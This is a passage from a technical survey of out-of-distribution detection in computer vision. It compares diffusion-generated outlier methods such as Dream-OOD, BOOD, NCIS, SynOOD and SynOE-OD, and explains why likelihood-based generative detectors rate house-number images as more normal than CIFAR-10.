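The variance $\sigma^2$ controls how far the sampled vectors lie from the class. In Du and colleagues' examples, pictures generated for "jellyfish" and "ladybug" gradually turn into other things as the variance increases. Detection on ImageNet-100 was best at a variance of about 0.03. At 0.2, the pictures were so different from the known classes that the classifier could reject them without learning much about what a jellyfish looks like, so they no longer helped. If the variance is too small, the pictures still show jellyfish,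 and the classifier learns to reject a class it should accept.

A separate experiment gives a rough idea of where a class ends. Du and colleagues used the same technique to generate extra pictures of known classes, then added them to the training data under those class labels. A picture that still shows its class should help the classifier.

| Variance | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|
| No generated pictures | 87.28% |
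| 0.005 | 87.62% |
| 0.01 | 88.46% |
| 0.02 | 87.72% |
| 0.03 | 87.28% |

The benefit disappears at a variance of 0.03, which is also the value that worked best for outliers. This suggests that many of the outliers no longer show their class, though some may. Outliers start from unusual photographs, while these extra pictures start from typical ones, so the outliers should stop showing their class at a lower variance.

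Using a single variance for all classes is still crude, because the same amount of noise may turn one ladybug into a different insect but leave another recognisable as a ladybug. Later methods choose the distance in other ways.

### BOOD: crossing the classifier's boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, use a classifier's own predictions to decide how far to move. They start with text-aligned vectors like Dream-OOD's and change each one in small steps that increase the classification error:

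$$z^{(k+1)} = z^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z^{(k)}), y)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ its loss and $\alpha$ the step size, set to 0.015. BOOD counts the steps until the predicted class changes. A pickup truck that already looks a little like a tank might need three steps, while a typical one might need thirty. BOOD keeps the 5% of vectors that need the fewest steps, pushes them across the boundary and then moves them two steps further. Stable Diffusion then turns the results into images.

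On Dream-OOD's benchmarks, this lowered the average FPR95 from 40.31% to 10.67% on CIFAR-100, but only from 38.76% to 35.37% on ImageNet-100. Most of the CIFAR-100 gain remained when Liao and colleagues replaced the boundary-crossing steps with random noise, which gave an FPR95 of 18.99%. The choice of starting vectors mattered more, since FPR95 rose to 44.26% when they kept the boundary steps but chose the vectors at random.

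The rule is also conceptually weak because a classifier's decision boundary separates known classes from one another, so a vector that leaves "pickup truck" enters the region of another known class, such as "tank". The picture may show an unfamiliar vehicle or just a tank. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that too many extra steps can push a vector back among the known classes, and two extra steps worked better than five. They also note that the classifier can misclassify these unfamiliar vectors and so misplace the crossing.

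### NCIS: a more flexible model of each class

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that Dream-OOD measures distance in the wrong space. Its encoder places photographs near their class names, but nothing ensures that Stable Diffusion would turn a photograph's vector back into a similar picture. Stable Diffusion might therefore produce a jellyfish from a vector outside the jellyfish cluster, or an outlier from one inside it.

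NCIS uses Stable Diffusion itself to find a vector for each training photograph. It starts with the vector for the class name and adds noise to the photograph. It then adjusts the vector so that Stable Diffusion predicts the added noise more accurately. Three adjustments are enough, but processing CIFAR-100 still took about 13 hours on eight powerful graphics cards.

NCIS also allows for classes whose vectors don't form a round cloud. If the vectors lie along a curve, a Gaussian fitted directly to them would also cover the empty space inside the bend. NCIS therefore trains a reversible network that straightens the curve, so that some coordinates stay almost constant within the class while the others vary. The network preserves volume, so it can't shrink everything to a point. NCIS fits a Gaussian in the straightened space, samples an unlikely point and reverses the network to get a vector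 for Stable Diffusion. A setting controls how far the samples lie from the class. Detection improved as the samples moved closer, until they became too similar to the training data.

BOOD and NCIS share Dream-OOD's benchmarks, so we can compare their published FPR95 values.

| Known classes | Outliers | Dream-OOD | BOOD | NCIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 58.75% | 5.42% | 14.43% |
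| CIFAR-100 | Places365 (scenes) | 70.85% | 40.55% | 8.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 24.25% | 2.06% | 21.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | iSUN (scenes) | 1.10% | 0.22% | 1.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 46.60% | 5.10% | 7.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average | 40.31% | 10.67% | 10.84% |
| ImageNet-100 | Average of four sets | 38.76% | 35.37% | 33.89% |

The two newer methods are almost level on average, and both improve much less on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-100. Doorenbos and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 for 250 passes through the data, whereas Du and colleagues used 100 for Dream-OOD. Yet Doorenbos and colleagues, who copied the Dream-OOD figures from its paper, attribute their gain to better outliers on the grounds that they kept its training settings.

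The choice of classifier matters too. On ImageNet-100, replacing the standard network with a larger one, ConvNeXt, lowered NCIS's FPR95 from 34.9% to 22.2%, a bigger improvement than NCIS made over Dream-OOD.

Doorenbos and colleagues changed the system one part at a time on CIFAR-100, using 6,400 outliers. Each row of the next table adds one change to the row above.

| Change | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
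| Dream-OOD's vectors, NPOS's sampling, nearest-neighbour resizing | 48.8% |
| Bilinear resizing | 33.5% |
| Gaussian model of each class | 29.5% |
| Vectors found with Stable Diffusion | 20.2% |
| Flexible model of each class | 18.6% |
| Random mixture of both resizing methods | 12.8% |

The flexible model, which gives the method its name, contributed only 1.6 points. Finding the vectors with Stable Diffusion contributed 9.3 points. The two changes to resizing together contributed 21.1 points, more than half of the total improvement, although they don't affect which outliers the system generates.

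### SynOOD: repainting known photographs

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynOOD, a system that replaces the subject of a real photograph. For a photograph of a panda, the multimodal language model LLaVA lists the other things in the picture, such as bamboo, a tourist or a railing. SynOOD gives this list to an inpainting model, a version of Stable Diffusion that redraws parts of an existing picture. The model replaces the panda with something else and keeps the background and style similar.

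An ordinary classifier then computes the energy score of the new picture. SynOOD uses the gradient of this score to adjust the noise from which the inpainting model starts, and repeats the process three times. The aim is a picture just beyond the point where the classifier would accept it. (The printed loss has the opposite sign and would make the picture look more normal, which is probably a misprint.)

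SynOOD trains CLIP rather than an ordinary classifier. It pairs each generated picture with one of NegLabel's dictionary words, trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image network, and adjusts about half of the word vectors. Its test uses ImageNet-1K as the known data, so the results aren't comparable with those of Dream-OOD, BOOD and NCIS.

| Outliers | NegLabel | CSP | SynOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
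| iNaturalist (plants) | 1.91% | 1.54% | 1.57% |
| SUN (scenes) | 20.53% | 13.66% | 20.46% |
| Places (scenes) | 35.59% | 29.32% | 12.12% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 25.52% | 22.94% |
| Average | 25.40% | 17.51% | 14.27% |

Li and colleagues report that SynOOD lowers FPR95 by 11.13 points compared with NegLabel and by 3.24 points compared with CSP. The gain over CSP comes entirely from the Places and Textures datasets. Oddly, SynOOD helps a lot on Places but hardly at all on the other scene dataset, and the paper gives no specific reason for the difference.

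Images close to the known data worked better than images generated directly from the dictionary words. Direct generation, with otherwise the same training, gave an average FPR95 of 21.93%. This agrees with Dream-OOD's poor results from class names. But the comparison doesn't show whether the gradient is necessary, because the version without it also generates images from scratch instead of starting from a known photograph.

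SynOOD may also produce false outliers, because LLaVA leaves out the main subject of the photograph but not the other 999 known classes. In one of the paper's examples, lipsticks turn into flowers. If those flowers were daisies, the picture would belong to a known class. In another, a cheeseburger becomes a set of separate ingredients, and people might disagree about whether it is still a cheeseburger.

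### Whether the pictures are outliers or just look generated

A detector trained on synthetic images could learn to recognise unseen classes, but also marks left by the generator or by later processing. Those marks would not help it detect a real photograph of an unseen class, such as a steam locomotive.

The resizing results in the NCIS experiments support the second explanation. CIFAR pictures are 32 pixels wide, so researchers shrink Stable Diffusion's output before training. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels and leaves jagged edges, while bilinear resizing blends neighbouring pixels. The choice of method shifted FPR95 by 15 points, even though it doesn't change what a picture shows. Doorenbos and colleagues found that detection was worse when the training outliers and the test images were resized with different methods. They conclude that detectors respond more to low-level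 image statistics than to meaning. Mixing both methods during training reduces this problem but doesn't rule out other artefacts.

The results on individual outlier sets support the same conclusion. Places365, LSUN and iSUN all contain photographs of scenes, yet Dream-OOD missed 71% of the images in Places365, 24% in LSUN and 1% in iSUN. A detector that recognised scenes as unfamiliar should have done about equally well on all three. Differences in how researchers prepared the datasets may explain much of the gap. They may also explain why the gains are so much larger on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet-100, where the pictures need less shrinking.

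Du and colleagues also tried to blend known classes by averaging the vectors of two class names, but the resulting pictures tended to show known classes. Training on these false outliers gave an FPR95 of 43.36% on CIFAR-100, although it should have made detection worse. That is only 3 points worse than Dream-OOD and far better than the softmax score's 80.15%. Much of Dream-OOD's gain on this benchmark may therefore have little to do with showing the classifier new kinds of object.

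Artefacts can't explain everything, though. Liao and colleagues generated pictures from known vectors near the decision boundary without pushing them across it, and FPR95 rose to 99.61%. These pictures came from the same generator as BOOD's successful outliers, so their content must have mattered. The AUROC was 7.83%, which means the detector scored outliers as more normal than known images in about 92% of pairs. The paper doesn't explain this reversal, which is hard to understand because training also rewarded the detector for accepting real photographs of the known classes.

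Results are weaker on near outliers, which offer fewer superficial cues. With ImageNet-100 as the known data, BOOD's FPR95 was 54.37% on NINCO and 75.48% on SSB-hard, compared with 57.08% and 77.29% for Dream-OOD. Liao and colleagues give no figures for a classifier trained without outliers, so it isn't clear how much either method helps.

The most direct evidence would come from having people label a sample of the pictures. Neither Du and colleagues nor Liao and colleagues report such a check. They show examples and describe them, as Doorenbos and colleagues and Li and colleagues also do. The audit of CoNAL's news texts needed only 400 labels to find that half of the texts belonged to known classes, so a similar audit of outlier pictures would take little work.

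It would also need a clear rule about what counts as an outlier. Doorenbos and colleagues show a leopard-print boot generated for "leopard" and a green clay hamster generated for "hamster". The boot is a useful near outlier because it belongs to a different class and shares only the leopard's pattern. The clay hamster, like the pencil sketch of a garbage truck, arguably still belongs to its original class but in an unfamiliar style. Training a classifier to reject it could also make the classifier reject other unusual pictures of hamsters.

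A developer can test for artefacts without human labels by generating ordinary pictures of the known classes with the same model and resizing them the same way. If the detector rejects many of these pictures, it is reacting to the generator. Adding the pictures to the training data as known examples would make the generator's artefacts useless as a cue. Du and colleagues had suitable pictures from their classification experiment, but they don't report using them this way.

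### Subjects the generator knows little about

All these systems can only produce the kinds of images their generator has learned to produce. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that BOOD may do worse on data very different from the diffusion model's training data. Doorenbos and colleagues name medical imaging as a field where Stable Diffusion can't produce realistic outliers, and suggest using a generator trained on that field. *GOOD* (2025) uses a ready-made classifier to steer the diffusion process, but it is also limited because its pretrained generator may not produce enough variety.

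Generated outliers could fail to help a chest X-ray classifier. If Stable Diffusion's pictures look like illustrations of X-rays, the detector can reject them by their style and learn nothing about an unlisted disease. Dream-OOD, BOOD and NCIS also start from the text vectors of class names, which may be of little use for rare diagnoses. None of the three papers measures how much detection suffers in such cases. Their experiments use everyday photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, so they also don't show how much newer generators would help.

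## SynOE-OD: unusual objects inserted into street scenes

An object detector has to box and name each object in an image, whereas an image classifier gives one answer for the whole image. A car's camera may record dozens of objects at once. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street-Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure and Transfer Learning*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) train a detector to also box unfamiliar objects, such as a sheep or a sofa on the road, and give them a label of their own. Their system, SynOE-OD, creates training outliers by painting them into photographs of ordinary traffic.

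### Objects that never get a box

A detector may box a sheep and call it a pedestrian, which is the same mistake a classifier makes. It may also draw no box and treat the sheep as background, like the road or the sky. Training encourages this because the labelled boxes cover only known classes, so the detector learns to ignore everything else. An outlier score can't help with an object the detector missed, since there is no box to score.

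In *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann (2024) counted these misses on RoadObstacle21, a set of street photographs with 557 objects such as stuffed toys, bottles and tree stumps.

| Detector | Objects found | Objects missed | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 56 | 501 | 91 |
| YOLOv8, an ordinary detector | 412 | 145 | 3,994 |
| Grounding DINO with two prompts | 457 | 100 | 350 |

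VOS missed nine objects in ten. It trains on synthetic feature vectors, which can improve the score of a box. But the vectors have no position in the picture, so they don't teach the detector where to draw boxes. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector that takes a text prompt and boxes whatever matches it, did much better with the prompts "foreground objects" and "objects on road". However, the researchers had to write different prompts for each test set to get good results.

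FPR95 doesn't measure how many objects the detector fails to box, so tests on street scenes use average precision (AP). To count as correct, a detector's box must overlap the true box by a minimum amount. The overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. If both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the detector's is 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. For a distant object of 30 by 30 pixels, the same error reduces the overlap to 0.20.

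AP is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of boxes that are correct) against recall (the share of objects found). The AP figures below are averages over ten minimum overlaps, from 0.50 to 0.95, that a box must reach to count as correct. A box with an overlap of 0.67 is correct at four of them. Higher AP is better, and every missed object lowers it.

### From ninety names to a training set

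Ilyas and colleagues asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street scene and got 90 names. Unlike the prompts used to get maths problems from Llama, this request contains no hint about the test sets beyond the setting. The list is less varied than its length suggests, because 62 of the names are animals, including the walrus and the platypus, and most of the rest are household items. Some entries also overlap, such as "guinea pig" and "cavy", and three sizes of pylon.

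The photographs come mainly from NuImages, a collection of driving scenes. The known classes are pedestrians and six kinds of vehicle. For each outlier, Stable Diffusion receives part of a photograph and a random name from the list, such as "penguin". It paints a penguin over a known object, such as a car, or onto an empty stretch of road. The part it receives is larger than the area to repaint, so that the new object fits its surroundings.

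Grounding DINO then finds the penguin within the repainted part and draws a tight box around it. A detector trains on the real known objects and the painted outliers, with one extra class for all outliers, so it learns to find unusual objects as well as label them. An extra class had worked for image classifiers only when the training outliers resembled those in the test, so the detector's success depends heavily on whether the 90 kinds of object are varied enough.

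### When the generator ignores the request

Inpainting models often fail to paint what the prompt describes. Manukyan, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) call this prompt neglect in *HD-Painter*, and say that the model commonly either fills the masked area with background or extends a nearby object that the mask partly covers. They suspect that the model gives more weight to the surrounding picture than to the text. A penguin on a motorway is a hard case because asphalt or another car would fit the surroundings better.

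Newer models may not solve this. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) reports that two stronger inpainting models, Flux and Qwen Image, focus on realistic objects that suit the scene and tend to be worse at painting objects that don't.

In SynOE-OD, prompt neglect leaves either empty road or another car where the penguin should be. Labelling either one as an outlier would train the detector to flag ordinary roads or cars. Ilyas and colleagues catch both failures by giving Grounding DINO the two names together, as in "penguin . car". If it finds a car, the object keeps its original label, and if it finds nothing, they discard the attempt. After these checks, there were 11% fewer outliers than attempts.

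Stable Diffusion was supposed to replace 9,952 cars, but 1,307 of them were still cars afterwards. Restoring the car label to these false outliers raised AP for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. That is a large effect, given that there were about 28 correctly labelled cars for each false outlier. It fits the earlier calculation that training with an extra class pushes a false outlier strongly out of its correct class.

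The check compares only two names, so if Stable Diffusion paints a van in place of a car, Grounding DINO may well accept the van as the car. It also depends on Grounding DINO recognising the painted object, which should be easier for a penguin than for crumpled styrofoam.

Redrawing the boxes mattered even more than correcting the labels. When the researchers trained with the original inpainting areas as boxes, AP for outliers fell from 46.9% to 1.3% on RoadObstacle21. A painted object rarely fills its area. An object of 60 by 70 pixels in an area of 100 by 100 has an overlap of 0.42, which is too low to count at any threshold used. A detector that learns to draw such loose boxes will score almost nothing even if it finds every object, so the fall doesn't mean that the detector could no longer find outliers.

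Painted outliers without boxes also harm training. Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 outliers in the pictures but removed their boxes. The AP of a fine-tuned Grounding DINO on RoadAnomaly21, a test set with many animals, fell from 29.3% to 20.1%. When they removed the same outliers from the pictures too, AP fell only to 28.4%. The detector had learned from the unlabelled objects to treat outliers as background. NuImages also contains real traffic cones and barriers, which are not among the known classes. These may do similar harm if they have no boxes in training.

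de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, use a similar automatic check for a related task, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. They paint an object onto the road, search the painted part for it with an open-vocabulary model and reject the picture if the model finds nothing. They also paint known objects, such as cars and people, into their test pictures, so that a model can't succeed just by telling painted objects from photographed ones.

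### Results on real street scenes

*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines three sets of real street photographs into one benchmark. RoadObstacle21 has 412 pictures, mostly with one or two objects. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 pictures from the web, some with flocks of several dozen sheep that a detector must box one by one. Fishyscapes Lost & Found has 275 pictures, mainly of lost cargo on the road. The table gives AP for outliers.

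| Test set | Best open-vocabulary baseline | SynOE-OD | Detector behind the SynOE-OD result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle21 | 48.5% | 57.6% | DINO-DETR |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 22.7% | 29.4% | Grounding DINO |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 22.7% | 39.2% | Grounding DINO |

The SynOE-OD column combines two detectors, DINO-DETR and Grounding DINO, and running both takes more compute than running one. DINO-DETR has a fixed list of classes and takes no text, and here it uses Swin-L, a large image network. Grounding DINO alone still beats the baseline on RoadObstacle21, with about 54%, so the gain doesn't come from the choice of detector. The baseline had the advantage of prompts written for each test set, including "animals" for RoadAnomaly21, whereas SynOE-OD uses one fixed name for the extra class.

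That name also affects Grounding DINO's results, since the model takes it as text input. Changing it from "OOD" to "anomaly" raised AP on RoadAnomaly21 from 21.4% to 26.9%, but lowered it by 1.7 points on LostAndFound, the larger dataset that Fishyscapes' images come from.

Ilyas and colleagues also retrained VOS for comparison and concluded that methods based on scores alone cannot recover missed objects. In the 2024 tests, VOS had an AP of 2.2% on RoadObstacle21. AP also counts objects that the detector never boxed, so this low result doesn't show that VOS's scores are useless.

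The clearest evidence that the painted outliers help comes from a smaller DINO-DETR. When it was trained without them and all its boxes were counted as outliers, its AP was 12.0% on RoadObstacle21, 2.4% on RoadAnomaly21 and 5.2% on LostAndFound. When it was trained with a quarter of the painted pictures, its AP rose to 46.4%, 26.1% and 29.9%. The detector can't have relied on traces of Stable Diffusion alone, because the test photographs contain none. A difference in how researchers resized whole pictures, which was a problem for Dream-OOD and its successors, wouldn't help the detector place its boxes either.

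Using all the painted pictures raised AP by at most another 2.3 points and lowered it for the known classes. For the three detectors, the total drop on known classes was between 1.4 and 2 points. The classes that lost the most training examples generally had the largest drops, as the results for the smaller DINO-DETR show.

| Known class | Training examples lost to outliers | Change in AP (points) |
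|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0% | −0.7 |
| Pedestrian | 0% | −0.9 |
| Car | 18% | −1.2 |
| Motorcycle | 23% | −2.4 |
| Truck | 33% | −2.2 |
| Trailer | 33% | −3.2 |
| Bicycle | 37% | −3.5 |

Buses and pedestrians lost no examples, so the extra class alone probably lowers scores by less than a point. Painting more outliers onto empty road and fewer over rare vehicles might avoid much of the remaining drop.

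A developer without real outliers would also have to decide when to stop training. When Ilyas and colleagues trained the smaller DINO-DETR for four passes through the data instead of one, AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% to 27.5%, while AP on known classes rose from about 34% to 41%. Without real outliers, a developer would see only the improvement on known classes. The researchers compared training settings on the same test sets they used for their main results, so those results may be somewhat optimistic.

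### Variety or lucky guesses

Of the 90 names from ChatGPT, 20 occur in the test sets. Eleven are animals and nine are road debris, such as pylons, cardboard and tyres. To find out how much this overlap helped, Ilyas and colleagues trained again without the 20 names. They also trained without 20 other names that occur in none of the test sets, such as the vacuum cleaner and the printer. Each change removed about 2,750 of the 15,604 outliers.

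| Names in training | DINO-DETR, RoadObstacle21 | DINO-DETR, RoadAnomaly21 | DINO-DETR, LostAndFound | Grounding DINO, RoadAnomaly21 | Grounding DINO, LostAndFound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Without the 20 correct guesses | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| Without 20 other names | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 25.1% |

Removing the correct guesses lowered Grounding DINO's result from 29.2% to 25.6%, and removing vacuum cleaners and printers instead lowered it to 25.1% (last row). The drop therefore seems to come from having less training material in general, rather than from losing the correct guesses. For DINO-DETR, the correct guesses mattered slightly more than the other names, by about a point on two of the three sets. Most of what either detector learned clearly carried over to kinds of object it had not seen in training.

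This is a better check than the CoNAL or EOE experiments provided, because neither included a deletion of unrelated names for comparison. However, as in CoNAL's experiments, names closely related to the deleted ones stayed on the list. About fifty other animals remained, so a detector tested on sheep could still have been trained on goats.

Each row comes from one training run per detector, which is too few to interpret small differences. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated DINO-DETR's training with the full list three times, its results on LostAndFound had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the gap between 30.5% and 31.5% could easily be chance. The 1.1-point gap on RoadObstacle21 is less likely to be chance, because the repeated runs there varied by only 0.1 points.

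In another run, Grounding DINO's AP on LostAndFound ranged from 30.0% to 26.4% over four passes, so the half-point difference between 25.6% and 25.1% is no evidence that correct guesses are harmless or that the other names are more useful. The drop of about 4 points from the full list is more likely to be real, but it is also uncertain.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of diversity, but deleting 20 names also removes about 18% of the outliers. They could have separated the effects of diversity and quantity by replacing the deleted objects with more examples of the remaining 70 kinds. The match between the training and test streets had an effect of similar size. Adding Cityscapes pictures with inserted objects raised Grounding DINO's AP on LostAndFound, which uses the same camera setup, by 4.3 points.

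### SyncOOD and Dream-Box

SyncOOD, from *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), uses objects painted into images to judge boxes that an existing detector has already drawn. For each known class, GPT-4 names objects of similar size and use, such as a mannequin or a scarecrow for a person. Stable Diffusion paints these over the known objects, and a segmentation model called SAM finds their outlines, which determine their boxes.

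Liu and colleagues discard an object if its new box differs too much from the original. They also compare the detector's feature vectors for the old and new objects, and keep the new object only if the similarity is neither very high nor very low. Very high similarity often means that the painting failed, and very low similarity can indicate a distorted picture. This filter needs no object names, but it may discard a genuine outlier that closely resembles the object it replaced.

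A small network then learns to separate known objects from painted ones by their feature vectors. The rest of the detector is unchanged, so accuracy on known classes can't drop, but the method still misses any object that the detector doesn't put a box around. With the 20 PASCAL VOC classes as known and objects from COCO as outliers, SyncOOD had an FPR95 of 36.44%, compared with 47.53% for VOS. Its AUROC was slightly worse, at 86.52% compared with 88.70%.

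Liu and colleagues removed every proposed name with the same or a similar meaning as a test class, so these results don't include lucky guesses of exact test classes. Using more names didn't help. FPR95 stayed between 36.87% and 37.91% with three to eight names per known class, which is some evidence that variety isn't the main factor, at least for a network that only scores boxes. The surroundings mattered much more. Generating a whole new picture of each object, instead of painting it into a real scene, raised FPR95 to 51.99%.

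*Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) trains the first stage of a detector, which proposes boxes, to treat painted outliers as objects. This should make the detector less likely to mistake unfamiliar objects for background. The later stages, which name the object and adjust its box, don't train on the outliers. A small network then uses the energy score to separate known objects from outliers. Isaac-Medina and Breckon avoid adding a class for outliers because unseen objects may look quite different from the generated ones. SynOE-OD's results on real obstacles weaken that objection, at least when the training outliers cover many kinds of object.

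Dream-Box makes its outliers by distorting the known classes. It either prompts for altered versions of the object, such as a transparent or melting one, or adds noise to the vector of the class name. The better approach had an FPR95 of 59.37% on the same pair of datasets, worse than VOS and slightly worse than the ordinary energy score without outliers (56.89%). The choice of outliers may be part of the reason, since a transparent bus is arguably still a bus. Isaac-Medina and Breckon also found that some painted objects still looked like the original class. Because Stable Diffusion could erase small objects, they left boxes of 2,000 pixels or less unchanged, though these often contain obstacles that are still far enough away for a driver to avoid.

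## Detecting outliers with a generative model of the normal data

A developer can also build a detector without any outliers by modelling only the normal data. A generative model learns from photographs of the known classes how probable an image is, and the detector flags inputs that have a low probability under the model or that the model reconstructs badly. This method doesn't need names or generated images of unseen classes, such as steam locomotives, or class labels for the training photographs.

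Several kinds of model compute a likelihood $p(x)$ for an image $x$. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Glow uses a reversible network to turn images into points from a bell-shaped distribution. Researchers usually report this likelihood in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where $D$ is the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so $D$ is 3,072.

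### House numbers look more normal than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of other images.

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| A single flat colour | 0.589 |

A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 needs 1.075 fewer bits per dimension to encode images of house numbers than to encode CIFAR-10 test photographs. That is about 3,300 bits over a whole image, and each bit saved doubles the likelihood. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured an AUROC of 8.3% on these two datasets, which means the likelihood-based detector misranks more than nine in ten pairs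 of one house number and one CIFAR-10 photograph.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder, another type of generative model. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and neither would stopping the training early. A model trained on clothing pictures gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and a model trained on celebrity faces gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. A developer can't fix this by reversing the score, because random noise correctly gets a very low likelihood and would then look normal. The effect also occurs in only one direction, since Glow trained on house numbers doesn't give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

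House numbers get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images partly because their pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less around it. Under a bell curve with variance 1, the log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. The average drop is therefore 0.5 for data with variance 1 but only 0.25 for data with variance 0.5. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a simplified version of Glow, whatever values its parameters take. They also raised the likelihood of ordinary photographs just by making them greyer.

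### High density is not the same as typical

A model can give an image a very high density and still almost never generate anything like it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions. Take 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of a point $x$ is

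$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert x\rVert$ is the distance from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, where the last term is zero. In a random sample, each value adds 1 to the squared distance on average, so $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The centre is therefore 1,536 nats more likely than a typical sample, which is a factor of about $10^{667}$.

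Yet nearly all samples lie about 55.4 from the centre (the square root of 3,072), give or take 2, because there is so little space near the centre. Moving from half that distance out to 55.4 lowers the density by a factor of about $10^{500}$, but the volume grows by a factor of $2^{3071}$, or about $10^{924}$. The chance that a sample lands within half the typical distance is below $10^{-424}$. If the centre represents a plain grey image, the model will practically never produce that image, even though it is the most likely single picture.

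Nalisnick and colleagues suspect that house numbers sit in a similar position under a model of CIFAR-10, since the model gives them high likelihoods but never generates them. They propose to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction:

$$T(x) = \big|-\log p(x) - \hat{H}\big|$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. In the Gaussian example, $T$ is about 1,536 at the centre and below 80 for most samples.

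The test fixes the house-number failure but not much else. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022), with CIFAR-10 as the known data, it raised Glow's AUROC from 6.1% to 88.6% for house numbers but lowered it from 52.3% to 40.3% for celebrity faces. The faces tended to have likelihoods closer to the CIFAR-10 average than CIFAR-10's own test pictures did. The test has the same weakness in the Gaussian example, where a point with one coordinate at 55.4 and all the others at zero passes perfectly.

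### Simple images and imperfect models

Serrà and colleagues looked at which images get high likelihoods. They took random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks until only a flat colour remained, and the likelihood rose steadily along the way. For models of CIFAR-10, likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation stronger than −0.9. House numbers are smooth and compress well, so they get high likelihoods. The correction is to subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per dimension:

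$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A high $S$ indicates an outlier, because the model then needs more bits to encode the image than a general-purpose compressor does. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Other images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8.3% | 95.0% | 8.3% | 92.9% |
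| Traffic signs | 60.9% | 93.1% | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 71.6% | 64.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 53.5% |
| CIFAR-10 test images (not outliers) | 56.4% | 61.8% | 50.6% | 51.4% |

The correction works well on images that differ obviously from CIFAR-10 but poorly on CIFAR-100, whose classes are near outliers. Even Glow's 73.6% is too optimistic, because Serrà and colleagues compared the outliers with training images, which Glow's score partly separates from new images of the same classes (last row).

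Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to errors in the model. They argue that sampling from the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers a probability of zero and the plain likelihood would detect them all. On the typicality account, by contrast, even a perfect model could give them a high density.

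A tiny error in the model can be enough to make outliers look more normal than normal images. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible outliers with a true probability of zero. If a model moves 1% of the probability from the normal images to the outliers, spread evenly, each normal image has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each outlier has 1 in a million, so every outlier looks more normal than every normal image. Yet 99% of the images the model generates are normal, and its average log-likelihood on normal data is only 0.01 nats worse than perfect. With 100 possible outliers instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough. House numbers may be such a small set, since there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

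This account fits another finding by Zhang and colleagues, that PixelCNN++ could keep high likelihoods on the normal data when they trained it directly to lower the density of outlier images. The network can therefore represent a better density, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether house numbers truly have zero probability under the CIFAR-10 distribution. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) disagree with the diagnosis. They built a test based on typicality and take its success as a sign that a likelihood test can fail even when the model is well calibrated.

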